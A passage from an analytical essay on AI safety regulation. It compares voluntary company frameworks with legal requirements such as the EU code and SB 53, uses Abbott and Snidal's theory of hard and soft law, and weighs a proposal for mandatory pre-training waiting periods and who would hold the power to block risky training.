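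OpenAI's two documents also contain evidence against the prediction. The company removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025, but the framework it wrote for regulators has categories for loss of control over a model and for "harmful manipulation", which covers influence operations and election interference. The EU code includes both among the risks signatories should address. In this case, legal requirements led OpenAI to cover more kinds of risk than it had chosen to cover voluntarily.

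However, OpenAI promises little about manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory, sets no tiers of severity for this risk, and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Enforcement may therefore have made OpenAI's promise broader but less precise. The public would be worse off if the same happened with cyberattacks or biological weapons, where precise thresholds already exist.

Legislators can reduce the problem by setting minimum content, as the EU code does for its signatories. A company then can't avoid a difficult subject by leaving it out, though it can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did. Legislators could also fine companies only for falling below the minimum or failing to disclose a change. Companies could then make extra promises without added legal risk, but outsiders would again have to rely on reputation to enforce those promises.

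### Hard law, soft law and the proposals of 2026

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, 2000) is the standard account of this choice. It compares agreements by how strongly the terms oblige the parties, how precise the terms are, and how much power a court or other outside body has to interpret and enforce them. Hard law scores high on all three, and soft law is weaker on at least one. SB 53 creates a firm obligation and gives the Attorney General power to enforce it, but specifies little about what developers should promise in their frameworks. OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity would use a precise measure, but they create no obligation yet and nobody has the power to enforce them.

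Abbott and Snidal argue that soft law can be a better choice than hard law, not just a failed attempt at it. Soft law is easier to negotiate, leaves the parties more freedom, and lets them learn before committing themselves. These advantages are greatest when nobody knows much about the problem. Anthropic's first policy is an example, since some of its tests and thresholds lasted only about a year. A 2023 statute that copied them could have bound companies to rules that even Anthropic no longer believed in.

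Hard law makes promises more credible and assigns someone to fill gaps when circumstances change. It is most valuable when parties have much to gain by breaking their promises. In the harder version of the two-company game, a penalty of more than 2 would make keeping the standard the better choice whatever the rival did. A company would find it harder to escape that penalty under a law than under a voluntary standard, which it could abandon.

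Abbott and Snidal wrote mainly about states, and there is no world government to compel them. A government can compel companies in its own territory, so hard law is easier to impose on companies than on states. This advantage shrinks when a company's most important rival is in another country. A US law could bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would not address either company's worries about Chinese developers.

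In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that US law require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The plan partly answers GovAI's earlier complaint that Anthropic was not pressing for regulation as hard as its own argument required.

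David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for established companies shaping rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a start-up can't, and a company that has said it won't pause alone would gain from a law that also made its competitors wait. But the power to block training would most affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Whether the plan would protect incumbents depends mainly on which developers it covered and who wrote the detailed requirements.

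A waiting period fixed in a statute would go out of date as development sped up or slowed down. A 90-day wait would take up half of a six-month release cycle but would be longer than a two-month one. Congress could follow the Montreal Protocol's approach by putting the duty to wait in the statute and letting an expert agency adjust the number of days within set limits.

Deciding who would hold the power to block training is harder. The same administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, and a judge found that it had unlawfully retaliated against the company over military terms. The administration's testing centre no longer publishes its assessments. A company could reasonably fear that officials would use the power to block training as leverage in an unrelated negotiation. Congress could limit that danger by requiring published reasons for each order, technical findings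 from a body that the White House can't overrule, and a fast appeal to a court. The order would stay in force during the appeal, because a court can't undo a dangerous training run that has already finished.
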